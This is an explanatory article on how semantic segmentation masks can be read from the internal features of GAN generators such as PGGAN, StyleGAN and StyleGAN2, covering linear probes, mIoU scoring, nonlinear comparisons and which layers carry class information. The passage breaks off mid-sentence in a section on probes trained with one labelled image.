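# Semantic segmentation in the internal features of GAN generators

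## GAN generators, feature maps and segmentation masks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one of them, the generator, produces images that can pass for photographs. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel in an image to a class such as hair, wheel or bed. Networks usually learn segmentation from large sets of images that people have outlined by hand. A GAN is trained without such outlines, yet the numbers inside a trained generator at a single pixel indicate which object or part that pixel belongs to. Researchers have used this to segment images from very few labels, edit generated pictures and make training data for other networks.

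### Adversarial training

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, the latent code, into an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training photographs and not from G. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two to counterfeiters and police, each side improving because the other does. Written out, both networks work on one quantity:

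V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real photograph and E is an average over many samples. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise V and adjusting G to lower it. Because both networks are differentiable, the gradient of D's output on a generated image shows how each of G's weights should change to make the image look more real. In theory, with unlimited capacity, training ends when the generated images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones and D outputs ½ for every image. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) lists the usual ways training fails in practice, including mode collapse, where different latent codes all produce the same image.

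In this procedure, each photograph is labelled only as real, and V has no term for objects, parts or boundaries. The discriminator is discarded after training, and the following sections concern only the generator.

### One latent code, from a 4×4 grid to an image

*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) introduced a generator usually called PGGAN. Its version for 1024×1024 portraits is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

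The latent code is 512 numbers. The first layer turns them into a 4×4 grid with 512 numbers at each of the sixteen positions. This output is a feature map. Each of its 512 slices, with one value per position, is a channel, or unit. Next comes a 3×3 convolution, which replaces the numbers at each position with weighted sums of the numbers there and at the eight neighbouring positions, using the same weights everywhere on the grid. A simple nonlinear function follows, which leaves positive values alone and shrinks negative ones. Then the network doubles the grid to 8×8 by copying each position into a 2×2 block, applies two more convolutions, doubles again, and so on up to full size. The channels get fewer as the grid gets finer:

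| Grid | Convolutional layers | Channels per layer | Channels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, 8×8, 16×16, 32×32 | 2 at each size | 512 | 4,096 |
| 64×64 | 2 | 256 | 512 |
| 128×128 | 2 | 128 | 256 |
| 256×256 | 2 | 64 | 128 |
| 512×512 | 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 1024×1024 | 2 | 16 | 32 |

The generator's last step uses 51 of the network's 23.1 million trainable parameters to convert the final feature map into colour. Each of the three colour values is a weighted sum of sixteen channels plus a constant, so a pixel's colour is, by design, a linear function of the last features. The network was not designed to make a pixel's class a linear function of those features.

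### What StyleGAN, StyleGAN2 and BigGAN changed

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, kept this ladder of grids in their StyleGAN but moved the place where the latent code enters. The ladder now starts from a learned 4×4×512 block of constants, identical for every image. The latent code goes through a separate eight-layer mapping network, which outputs another 512 numbers, w. At each layer, a learned linear map (with an offset) turns w into a "style": one scale and one bias for every channel. The layer applies them through an operation known as adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN:

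AdaIN(xᵢ) = sᵢ · (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ + bᵢ

In this formula, xᵢ is channel i, μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over all positions, and sᵢ and bᵢ are the scale and bias from the style. The same sᵢ and bᵢ apply at every position, so a style can strengthen or weaken a channel across the entire image but cannot directly target a single region, such as the top left corner. If a channel is active where there is hair, the outline of that active region has to come from the spatial pattern already in the grid and from the convolutions applied to it.

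The only other input that varies by position is noise, one random value per position at each layer, which determines details such as how individual hairs fall. Karras and colleagues argue that noise could not control something like pose, because independent random values at each pixel would produce spatially inconsistent images, which the discriminator would detect.

They also swapped styles between pairs of generated faces, a few layers at a time. Taking the 4×4 and 8×8 styles from a second face copied its pose, face shape and eyeglasses. The 16×16 and 32×32 styles carried smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, while the styles for finer grids carried mostly the colour scheme and fine texture. Different layers evidently control different kinds of content, which is a reason to read from all of them at once.

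A year later, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) introduced StyleGAN2 in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*. They traced blob-like blemishes in StyleGAN's images to AdaIN, which normalizes each channel separately and so can erase information in the channels' relative sizes. StyleGAN2 instead builds the style's scale, still one per channel, into the convolution weights and then corrects for the expected size of the output.

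Their other change concerns the output. PGGAN and StyleGAN convert only the last feature map to colour. In StyleGAN2 every resolution has its own conversion to red, green and blue, and the network enlarges these partial images and adds them up:

image = Σᵣ enlarge(toRGBᵣ(xᵣ))

where xᵣ is the feature map at resolution r. Karras and colleagues arrived at this by trial, comparing three generator designs with three discriminator designs. On faces, the summed output with a residual discriminator (one whose blocks add their result to their input) brought the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, down from 4.32 to 3.31. On cars, a residual generator actually did better on that measure, 2.66 against 3.19, though it did worse on a measure of how smoothly the image changes with the latent code. *Rethinking Image Skip Connections in StyleGAN2* (2024)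 remarks that the choice rested on experiments and still needed a theoretical explanation. Whether the summed output helps to explain why masks are easy to read is a matter for the section on what a generator has to represent.

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of many kinds of object. Its generator takes the class to draw as an input. A learned code for that class, together with a chunk of the latent code, sets the scale and bias of each channel, much as a style does. BigGAN's training therefore used labels, but only one per image, such as the breed of a dog, with no information about which pixels the dog occupies.

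### A feature vector for every pixel

A segmentation labels every pixel, but most feature maps have far fewer positions than the image has pixels. The standard fix predates the work on GANs and comes from research on recognition networks. The early layers of these networks locate edges precisely but cannot distinguish a horse's leg from a tree trunk, while the late layers can distinguish them but have lost the exact location. *Hypercolumns for Object Segmentation and Fine-grained Localization* (Hariharan, Arbeláez and colleagues, 2014) combined the layers by enlarging their feature maps to a common size and stacking them, so that every location had one long list of numbers, called its hypercolumn.

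The same method works on a generator, whose layers go from coarse to fine. For example, a toy generator might have a 2×2 feature map with one channel, followed by a 4×4 feature map with two channels, and produce a 4×4 image.

1. Enlarge the 2×2 map to 4×4. With plain copying, each of its values now covers a block of four pixels.
2. Stack it on the 4×4 map. There are now three channels of equal size.
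3. Pick a pixel and read straight down through the stack. The three numbers are its per-pixel feature vector.

For PGGAN's eighteen convolutional layers, this gives 5,088 numbers per pixel, the sum of the table's last column. *DatasetGAN* (Zhang, Ling and colleagues, 2021) reports 5,056 for its StyleGAN features. About four fifths of PGGAN's numbers come from grids of 32×32 or coarser, where each position covers at least a 32×32-pixel patch of the final image. Adjacent pixels therefore have nearly the same vector, and a sharp outline between hair and forehead probably depends a good deal on the remaining fifth, which comes from finer grids.

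At 1024×1024 pixels, the stack's 5,056 channels come to about 5.3 billion numbers per image. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on a random sample of pixels from each image, and *BigDatasetGAN* (2022) lists the memory use as a drawback of the approach. A linear classifier avoids most of the problem. Enlarging a feature map takes weighted averages of neighbouring values, and the classifier takes a weighted sum across channels, so the two steps can be done in either order. One can compute class scores on the small grids first and then enlarge only the scores, which have a handful of channels instead of hundreds. Hariharan and colleagues used this shortcut in 2014, and Xu and Zheng prove that it works for generator features in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021).

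### Scoring a segmentation mask

A segmentation mask assigns each pixel of an image to exactly one class. To score a predicted mask, researchers compare it with a reference mask, drawn by a person or produced by an existing segmentation network (a teacher segmenter). For each class, they compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that both masks assign to the class divided by the number that at least one mask assigns to it. The mean IoU over all classes is called the mIoU.

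Here is a 4×4 portrait with hair (H), face (F), one eye pixel (E) and background (B):

```
Reference     Prediction
H H H H       H H H B
H F E B       H F F B
H F F B       H F F B
B F F B       B F F B
```

The prediction has two errors. One hair pixel became background, and the eye became face.

| Class | In both masks | In at least one | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |
| Face | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |
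| Eye | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Background | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |

The mIoU is (0.83 + 0.83 + 0 + 0.80) / 4, or about 0.62, although 14 of the 16 pixels (88%) are right. A class with one pixel counts as much as a class with thousands. An mIoU of 50% may therefore mean that the masks are inaccurate for every class, or that they are good for large things but miss the small ones entirely.

Xu and Zheng average each class's IoU over the images where the class occurs in at least one of the two masks. If even one pixel is predicted as "hat" in an image of a bareheaded person, that image therefore contributes an IoU of zero to the average for hats.

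### Probes, and why a probe needs a generated image

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's features without changing the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term for linear classifiers and compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. Its probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the list of features, W holds one row of weights for each class, b holds one constant for each class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For segmentation, h is the feature vector of one pixel, and the probe assigns that pixel the class with the highest score. The probe has no access to the vectors of neighbouring pixels, so the generator's convolutions must already have put any information it uses about the surroundings into that pixel's vector.

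Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small, untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits, and the probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% across its randomly initialized layers. Good probe accuracy therefore does not by itself show that training put the information into a convenient form. The natural control is to use the same probe on an untrained network.

Another limitation of probes on a generator is that they need the generator's features, which a photograph from a camera doesn't have. The usual workaround is GAN inversion, a search for a latent code whose generated image reproduces the photograph. The search repeatedly generates an image, measures how much it differs from the target, and adjusts the code to reduce the difference. In the StyleGAN2 paper, Karras and colleagues ran such a search over w and the noise inputs. It reproduced StyleGAN2's own images almost perfectly,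 but its reconstructions of real photographs differed clearly from the originals, even though those photographs were in the training set. Allowing a separate w for each layer gives a closer match, but the search can then also reproduce pictures that the generator would never produce from a single w. In either case, the probe segments the reconstruction, so its mask fits the photograph only as well as the reconstruction does.

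### What needs explaining

A generator's features trivially contain the segmentation mask, because the generator computes the image from its features and a good segmentation network can compute a mask from the image. Chaining the two gives a decoder from features to masks. This decoder would work on any generator that draws recognizable objects, and it would reveal nothing about how the features are organized. By the same reasoning, the latent code and noise inputs contain the mask too, since together they determine the image. Xu and Zheng acknowledge this at the outset and say the interesting question is how easily one can extract the mask.

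A network's computation does not add information, but it can rearrange the information so that a simple model can use it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed next to the same picture as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

The simpler a decoder can be while still recovering the mask, and the fewer labelled images it needs, the more of the segmentation must already be present in the features. A decoder with many layers, or one trained on a hundred thousand masks, may be doing the segmentation itself. Xu and Zheng claim that a linear map, which is close to the simplest possible decoder, is enough. The next section examines that claim.

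Researchers call the masks "emergent", meaning only that the generator was trained without masks. People still had a hand in the data. BigGAN had class labels, and PGGAN's portraits came from CelebA-HQ, a face collection that Karras and colleagues prepared by using existing annotations of the eyes and mouth to rotate and crop each photograph. Noses therefore sit in roughly the same spot in every picture, so a decoder that ignored the features and always drew one average face would still get a fair number of pixels right. The features may also encode position. De Mitri and colleagues report that the designers of StyleGAN3, StyleGAN2's successor, found unintended references to pixel coordinates in StyleGAN2's intermediate layers. Bedrooms and churches are therefore the harder test, because their layout varies far more between photographs.

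## Linear classifiers trained on many labelled images

Xu and Zheng tested their claim on nine generators: a PGGAN, a StyleGAN and a StyleGAN2 each for faces, bedrooms and churches. For each generator they trained a linear probe, which they call a Linear Semantic Extractor (LSE), on about fifty thousand labelled images. In all nine cases, the LSE came within 8% of the better of two small nonlinear networks. On StyleGAN2's images, its IoU with the reference masks is above 90% for large regions such as walls, beds and hair, but it mostly fails on hats and flowers.

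### The Linear Semantic Extractor

Suppose a generator has N layers, the last of which outputs the image, and there are m classes. Layer i produces a feature map xᵢ with cᵢ channels. The LSE has a separate table of weights Tᵢ for each layer except the last, with one row per class and one column per channel. Multiplying Tᵢ by the channel values at a grid position gives m class scores for that position. The LSE does this everywhere on every grid, enlarges the resulting score maps to image size and adds them up:

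S = Σᵢ upsample(Tᵢ xᵢ), for i from 1 to N − 1

S contains m scores for each pixel, and the pixel gets the class with the highest score. The formula matches the form of StyleGAN2's output stage, with class scores in place of red, green and blue values.

The previous section noted that one can enlarge first and apply the weights afterwards. The proof takes two lines. Bilinear enlargement computes each new pixel from the four grid positions around it. If the pixel lies a fraction α of the way across and β of the way down, then

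upsample(x) = (1 − β)[(1 − α)x₁₁ + αx₁₂] + β[(1 − α)x₂₁ + αx₂₂]

If Tx replaces x in all four terms, T can be factored out because the factors containing α and β are scalars, so upsample(Tx) = T · upsample(x). A nonlinear step between T and the upsampling would break this equality, because the average of several clipped values generally differs from the clipped average.

The sum therefore becomes

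S = Σᵢ Tᵢ · upsample(xᵢ) = TX

where X is the stack of enlarged feature maps and T is all the weight tables side by side. At a single pixel, X is just that pixel's feature vector, and the score for a class is the dot product of the vector with one row of T.

For an example, take the toy generator from the previous section, which has one channel on a 2×2 grid and two channels on a 4×4 grid. Is the second pixel in the top row hair or face? It lies a quarter of the way between the two top positions of the coarse grid. If those hold the values 2 and 6, the coarse channel at this pixel is 0.75 · 2 + 0.25 · 6 = 3. Let the two fine channels be 1 and 2. The feature vector is then (3, 1, 2), and a trained T might give these scores:

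| Class | Coarse weight | First fine weight | Second fine weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 2 | −1 | 1 | 6 − 1 + 2 = 7 |
| Face | 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 |

The classifier labels the pixel as hair, with a softmax probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. Applying the weights before enlargement gives the same hair score of 7. The hair weight turns the coarse values 2 and 6 into scores of 4 and 12, enlargement gives 0.75 · 4 + 0.25 · 12 = 6, and the fine channels add 1.

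Training adjusts T to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over pixels of the negative log probability the probe gives the correct class. For this pixel, the loss is about 0.05 if the label is hair and about 3.05 if it is face.

### Labels from a teacher segmenter

Drawing masks by hand for tens of thousands of generated images would cost too much, so Xu and Zheng used segmentation networks to label them. For faces, they trained a UNet, a common type of segmentation network, on CelebAMask-HQ, which contains 30,000 portraits with hand-drawn masks. They merged the left and right classes for eyes, ears and brows, and merged the rare necklace class into the neck class, which left 15 classes including the background. For bedrooms and churches, they used a DeepLabV3 network trained to recognise 150 classes on ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes.

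Each generator produced 51,200 images for training and another 10,000 for testing, and the teacher segmented them all. For the StyleGAN2 face model, trained on the FFHQ photo collection, T has 15 rows and 5,568 columns, or 83,520 weights. Even at the teacher's resolution of 512×512, the training images contain about 13 billion labelled pixels, so the LSE could hardly have memorized them.

A drawback of this design is that the scores measure agreement with another network rather than with a person. The LSE loses points when it correctly labels a cushion that the teacher mistook for a pillow, and it can gain points by copying the teacher's errors if they are regular enough to learn.

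In a related setting, linear classifiers beat chance even on an attribute that the images don't contain. In *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) trained linear classifiers on the latent codes of a bedroom generator, with labels from a network that rates images for 102 scene attributes. For each attribute, they used the 2,000 images with the highest ratings as positives and the 2,000 with the lowest as negatives, so guessing would be right half the time. The least accurate classifier, for "railroad", was still right 72.3% of the time, although the bedrooms contain no railroads. The rating network scores some bedrooms a little higher than others for "railroad", and a linear classifier can partly predict which.

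This is probably a minor problem for beds and walls, since a bedroom wall is hard to mislabel. It matters more for classes with low scores, because the scores alone don't show whether the errors are caused by the generator, the probe or the teacher.

### Two nonlinear rivals

Xu and Zheng reason that if the features encode classes linearly, a nonlinear probe should do no significantly better than a linear one. To test this, they built two Nonlinear Semantic Extractors. NSE-1 keeps the structure of the LSE but replaces each weight table with three convolutional layers, separated by ReLU, a nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero. NSE-2 maintains a hidden feature map, starting at the coarsest resolution. At each step, it doubles the map's size and adds what it extracts from the generator's layers at the new resolution.

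The table shows the mIoU of each, in percent, along with how far the LSE falls below NSE-1 as a share of NSE-1's score.

| Generator | Images | LSE | NSE-1 | NSE-2 | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | Faces | 65.5 | 66.5 | 65.9 | 1.6% |
| PGGAN | Bedrooms | 33.2 | 34.3 | 30.7 | 3.2% |
| PGGAN | Churches | 51.3 | 53.0 | 49.5 | 3.2% |
| StyleGAN | Faces | 69.1 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 1.9% |
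| StyleGAN | Bedrooms | 39.9 | 43.3 | 38.9 | 7.8% |
| StyleGAN | Churches | 35.4 | 37.8 | 34.0 | 6.3% |
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 79.7 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 1.7% |
| StyleGAN2 | Bedrooms | 53.9 | 55.8 | 52.1 | 3.4% |
| StyleGAN2 | Churches | 37.7 | 38.7 | 35.3 | 2.6% |

NSE-1 is the best of the three on every model, usually by one or two points. NSE-2 performs worse than the LSE on all six scene models. Xu and Zheng trained all three probes for the same 6,656 steps and report that each converged, but NSE-2 is more flexible than the linear probe, so its worse results suggest that it was probably not trained as well as it could have been. NSE-2 is therefore weak evidence of how much a nonlinear probe could extract, and the comparison between linear and nonlinear probes depends mostly on NSE-1.

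NSE-1 is a small network, and the decoder from the previous section, which finishes the image and then segments it, would easily score higher. With the teacher as its segmenter, that decoder scores 100% by definition, because the teacher's output is the reference. Xu and Zheng reasonably leave such decoders out as uninformative, but their experiment then tests only the small end of the wide range between three convolutional layers and a full segmentation network. The LSE scores 20 points below the teacher on StyleGAN2's faces and 62 points below on its churches. The results therefore support the claim that a linear decoder can get most of what a small nonlinear one can from these features, which is narrower than the claim that the classes are linear.

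The LSE also has less information than the extractors it is compared with, because it uses only the pixel's own feature vector, while their 3×3 convolutions include neighbouring positions. Three successive convolutions cover a 7×7 patch, which is nearly half the width of the image on a 16×16 grid. NSE-1's small advantage could therefore come from the nonlinearity, the neighbouring features or both.

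*Repurposing GANs for One-shot Semantic Part Segmentation* (Tritrong, Rewatbowornwong and Suwajanakorn, 2021) includes a comparison that helps to separate the two. They trained six probes on StyleGAN2 features with a single labelled face and ten classes. Three worked pixel by pixel and differed only in the number of hidden layers, and the other three were convolutional networks of increasing size. The scores are weighted IoU, which weights each class by its number of pixels, so they are not comparable with the mIoU values above.

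| Probe | Uses neighbouring pixels | Weighted IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | 74.0 |
| One hidden layer | No | 72.2 |
| Two hidden layers | No | 74.1 |
| Small convolutional | Yes | 73.4 |
| Medium convolutional | Yes | 75.2 |
| Large convolutional | Yes | 77.9 |

Adding two hidden layers to the linear probe raised its score by a tenth of a point, while the large convolutional network scored almost four points higher than the linear probe. This suggests that information from neighbouring pixels helps more than nonlinearity, at least when there is only one training image. The hidden layers might help more with thousands of images, and even with one, Tritrong and colleagues found that the probe with two hidden layers drew more accurate boundaries around hair.

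### From walls to hats

The averages hide a very wide spread between classes. Here are some of Xu and Zheng's per-class IoU scores for StyleGAN2:

| Face class | LSE | NSE-1 | Bedroom class | LSE | NSE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 95.9 | 97.0 | Wall | 91.3 | 92.2 |
| Hair | 92.9 | 94.2 | Bed | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| Eye | 91.0 | 92.1 | Window | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Brow | 83.5 | 88.2 | Lamp | 59.3 | 62.3 |
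| Eyeglasses | 69.9 | 72.4 | Pillow | 45.6 | 48.0 |
| Earring | 22.8 | 34.0 | Chandelier | 18.1 | 18.6 |
| Hat | 11.1 | 12.9 | Flower | 11.8 | 12.4 |

Size explains only part of the differences in score. Eyes are tiny and score 91.0, while a hat can fill a quarter of the picture and scores 11.1. Eyes appear in nearly every portrait, in nearly the same place. Hats are rare in the training photographs, and Xu and Zheng conjecture that the generator therefore represents them badly. Images of bareheaded people lower the hat score further, because they count as zero when a few stray pixels are labelled "hat". The nonlinear NSE-1 does hardly better on hats, so linearity is not the main cause of the low score.

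The gap is wider for earrings, where NSE-1 scores 34.0 and the linear LSE scores 22.8, a third lower. StyleGAN's bedroom model, which has the largest overall gap, also shows large differences on some classes. NSE-1 scores 24.1 on light fittings against 11.0 for the LSE, and 27.8 on ceiling fans against 18.2. Together with lamps, those two classes account for almost half of the total difference across 19 classes. The LSE is nearly as good as NSE-1 on walls and beds, and most of the gap comes from a few small objects.

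The bedroom and church averages also depend on which classes Xu and Zheng kept. Most of ADE20K's 150 classes never occur in a bedroom, so they trained all three probes on the full list and then dropped every class on which all three scored below 10%. This was meant to remove classes that the generator doesn't draw, but it would also remove any that the generator draws and none of the probes can detect, which is a failure worth knowing about. All the scene averages therefore cover only classes on which at least one probe scored at least 10%.

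Average scores can mislead when comparing generators, because the list of surviving classes differs from model to model. On the five classes that all three church models share (building, sky, tree, road and grass), the LSE averages 57.4 for PGGAN, 60.2 for StyleGAN and 66.1 for StyleGAN2. The overall averages rank PGGAN above StyleGAN2, at 51.3 and 37.7, but PGGAN's covers six classes and StyleGAN2's covers eleven, including people, cars and stairs at 18% or less. The shared classes indicate that newer generators have more readable features, although the teacher may also make fewer mistakes on more realistic pictures.

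The reported mIoU for StyleGAN2 on faces is 79.7, but the fourteen printed class scores average only 76.4, and adding a perfect background score would raise that to just 78.0. The bedroom and church averages do match the printed scores, so the face average was presumably calculated differently. The discrepancy is too small to affect the overall conclusions.

### Cones and class centres

The LSE adds no constant to its scores, and this gives it a simple geometry. The feature vectors that it assigns to class k are

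Rₖ = { x : T⁽ᵏ⁾x > T⁽ʲ⁾x for every other class j }

where T⁽ᵏ⁾ is row k of T. Doubling a vector doubles all of its scores and leaves the winner the same. In the example above, (6, 2, 4) would score 14 for hair and 8 for face. And if two vectors both belong to class k, so does every vector on the line between them. Each class therefore occupies a convex cone with its tip at the origin, and only the direction of a feature vector matters, not its length.

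This holds for any linear classifier without a constant, however accurate it is. Xu and Zheng proposed the stronger hypothesis that the features of each class gather around a central direction within its cone. To test it, they generated 3,000 faces with StyleGAN, scaled every pixel's vector to length one and averaged the vectors of each class. They then used these averages as the rows of T, with no further training. They judged the masks from sample pictures, without reporting a score, and found them reasonable, with some errors near the boundaries.

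They also measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They drew 4,000 vectors for each class, 200 from any one image, and compared every vector in one class with every vector in another. In most classes, the vectors were more similar to each other than to those of any other class. This is consistent with each class having a central direction, but doesn't show that these directions are good enough to segment with.

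A year later the first author came back to the question and put numbers on it. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning*, averaged the features of each class into a centroid, assigned each pixel in new images to the nearest centroid and compared the result with a trained linear classifier:

| Face generator | Nearest centroid, mIoU | Linear classifier, mIoU |
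|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 49.6 | 82.7 |
| StyleGAN | 46.6 | 73.8 |
| PGGAN | 41.8 | 69.3 |

(The 82.7 is no improvement on the earlier 79.7. The 2022 experiment had a different teacher and read from fewer layers.)

The centroids lose about 30 points everywhere, so it is wrong, or at best very rough, to picture each class as bunched around the middle of a cone. Classes can be long, bent or lopsided and still have flat boundaries between them. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three irregular groups of points in a plane that straight lines separate perfectly but standard clustering methods mix up.

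A simpler version has two strips. The points of class A are spread evenly along the line y = 1, from x = −2 to x = 10, and those of class B along y = −1, from x = −10 to x = 2. The horizontal axis separates the classes without error. The centroids are (4, 1) and (−4, −1). The leftmost point of A, at (−2, 1), is 6 units from its own centroid and only about 2.8 from the other, so the nearest-centroid rule wrongly assigns it to B. The distances depend mostly on x, although only y reliably separates the classes.

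Something like this probably happens in a generator. A hair pixel's features have to record whether the hair is blond or black, in sunlight or in shade, and all of this affects the distances between feature vectors. A trained classifier can give such differences a weight near zero, which the nearest-centroid rule can't do even though it also draws flat boundaries between classes. The 30 points come from the labels, which show which directions in the feature space to use and which to ignore. Finding the classes without labels is therefore harder than it first seemed, which is why Xu and colleagues designed their clustering algorithm, KLiSH, around flat boundaries (covered in a later section).

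They also checked a stricter form of separability with a set of binary support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that each try to separate one class from all the others with a margin. This is harder than the LSE's task, because each SVM needs a single flat boundary with its class alone on one side, while the LSE only has to rank the right class above the others. On StyleGAN2's faces, the LSE scored 82.7 and the SVMs 81.7. On StyleGAN's bedrooms, the LSE scored 37.3 and the SVMs 30.9, which is 17% lower. The stricter property holds about as well as the looser one for faces and noticeably less well for some scenes. The literature calls classes linearly separable when a linear classifier does well, but neither result meets the textbook definition, which allows no errors.

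### Which layers to read from

The LSE uses every layer at once. Xu and Zheng also examined each layer's own contribution by adding a small penalty during training for errors in that layer's separate score map. They show in pictures, without scores, that the masks became more refined from the first layers to the last and that the layers with the most class information were often near the middle of the network.

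Tritrong and colleagues do give scores. They split StyleGAN2's layers into three groups by grid size and trained their large convolutional probe on each group and combination, again with one labelled face:

| Grids | Weighted IoU |
|---|---|
| 4×4 and 8×8 | 59.6 |
| 16×16 and 32×32 | 79.1 |
| 64×64 to 512×512 | 69.0 |
| 4×4 to 32×32 | 75.2 |
| 16×16 to 512×512 | 75.0 |
| All, 4×4 to 512×512 | 77.9 |

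The middle group scores far higher than either of the others, and adding layers to it lowers the score slightly. Extra features can't remove information, so the drop must come from training. With one image, a probe that has more inputs has more ways to fit accidental patterns. The differences between 75 and 79 may also be partly due to chance, since the choice of the one labelled image alone can shift a score by several points. The low score of the coarsest group is easier to believe, because an 8×8 grid has only 64 positions for the whole image. Weighted IoU also favours the middle layers somewhat, because large regions count for more and fine outlines have little effect on it.

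With many labels, the middle layers seem to matter less. To fit the features in memory, Xu and colleagues' 2022 experiment took one layer per resolution, starting from the finest grid and stopping before the total passed 1,000 channels. For StyleGAN2's faces, that gave five layers with 992 channels, on grids from 64×64 up to 1024×1024. Their linear classifier reached 82.7 without direct access to the 16×16 and 32×32 features that did best with one label. The finer layers evidently retain information from the coarser ones in a form that a linear classifier can use.

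The coarser layers seem to help with scenes. The 2022 scene experiments used the same kind of teacher as in 2021 and nearly as many images, but for StyleGAN2 they used only layers with grids of 64×64 and finer. The score dropped from 53.9 to 45.2 for bedrooms and from 37.7 to 35.2 for churches. Training also differed in other ways, so the missing layers may not explain the whole drop.

Three other works reached compatible results with other methods. *Generator Knows What Discriminator Should Learn in Unconditional GANs* (2022) applied k-means, which groups vectors around a chosen number of centres, to each StyleGAN2 layer separately. With six groups, the early layers yielded rough object locations and the later ones yielded object parts, except for the last feature map. Its groups followed low-level features rather than meaning, which makes sense because all that remains at that layer is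 to produce colours.

*Segmentation in Style* (2021) also clusters StyleGAN2 features, mostly from the seventh or ninth layer, on grids of 64×64 or 128×128. Clusters from earlier layers were coarser and had clearer meaning than those from later layers, and joining features from several layers brought no visible improvement. In *Application of DatasetGAN in medical imaging* (2022), features from the last four of the generator's seven blocks worked about as well as features from all seven.

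No single layer is best. Layers with coarse grids lack the resolution to draw a mask, and the last layer has shifted towards representing colour, but a broad range of layers in between works. How many of these layers a probe needs depends on the number of labels and on the images.

### From layout to colour

A probe can read a class from a layer's features even if an earlier layer determined it. Finding the layer that determines a class requires changing individual layers and observing the effect on the image. Yang and colleagues did this for StyleGAN by changing the styles, which are the per-channel scales and biases that the latent code sets at each layer.

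Their main model learned from a mixture of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. They first generated 500,000 images and rated them for four kinds of property, using existing networks for the first three and a histogram of each image's hues for the last:

- the layout of the room, measured by where the corner between two walls falls relative to the centre of the picture
- the type of room, which depends on the objects in it
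- scene attributes such as indoor lighting
- the colour scheme

For each property they trained a linear classifier to tell the codes of high-rated images from those of low-rated ones. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, n, is the direction in which the property should increase. Then they moved 1,000 new codes a fixed distance λ along n, rated the new images and averaged the gains:

Δs = average of max(F(G(z + λn)) − F(G(z)), 0)

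F is the rating and G is the generator. This second step filters out false positives such as the railroad, because moving a code along the railroad direction does not add a railroad to the bedroom. To compare layers, they replaced z with the style of one layer at a time.

The effects fell into an orderly sequence over StyleGAN's 14 layers. Yang and colleagues also had 20 people look at edited images and choose the group of layers that best changed each property:

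| Layers | Grids | Property they control best | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4×4 | Layout | 95% |
| 3–6 | 8×8 and 16×16 | Objects and type of room | 90% |
| 7–12 | 32×32 to 128×128 | Attributes such as lighting | 85% |
| 13–14 | 256×256 | Colour scheme | 75% |

When Yang and colleagues changed the styles of the first two layers, only the layout changed, even if they used a direction they had found for lighting or colour. Changing the room type at the right layers replaced some objects and left the rest unchanged. When they turned 500 living rooms into bedrooms and segmented the images before and after, floors and ceilings mostly stayed as they were, while sofas became beds and pillows. In one example, a lamp stayed where it was.

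This extends what Karras and colleagues saw when they swapped styles between faces, where the coarse layers controlled pose and the fine layers controlled colour. The layout measure works only for indoor scenes, some of the attribute ratings are unreliable, and a search for straight directions will miss any property that the codes represent nonlinearly. The layer comparison cannot include PGGAN, because its latent code enters only at the first layer. For BigGAN, Yang and colleagues compared only two halves of the network, and attributes responded best to the later half, as in StyleGAN.

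The sequence also fits the layer scores for masks, though one set of results comes from rooms and the other from faces. The 8×8 and 16×16 grids mostly determine which objects StyleGAN draws. With one label, masks are easiest to read from the 16×16 and 32×32 grids, at about the point where the objects are settled and the grid is fine enough to show their shapes.

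## Classifiers trained on one to sixteen labelled images

Cutting the training set from 51,200 labelled images to sixteen lowers the LSE's mIoU on StyleGAN2's images by only 9 to 12 points. With one labelled image, the LSE still gets 70% of its full score on faces, but only 40% on bedrooms. A probe trained on one image can only work on other images if the same part has similar features in all of them. The accuracies in the previous section don't establish this similarity, because a probe trained on tens of thousands of images may find weights that suit all of them even if the features of hair in one image have little in common with those in another.

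### What a probe can learn from one image

At 512×512, one image supplies 262,144 labelled pixels, about three times the number of weights in the LSE for StyleGAN2's faces. But the pixels are strongly correlated. All the hair pixels, for example, show one head of hair, in one colour and one light. About 3,600 of the 5,568 channels also come from grids of 32×32 or coarser, which each have at most 1,024 positions for the whole image. One image therefore leaves many of the weights undetermined, so a huge number of settings fit it equally well, and many of those would fail on other images.

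The features affect which of these settings training arrives at. Suppose the weights start at zero and training uses plain gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. Each step changes the weights for class k by

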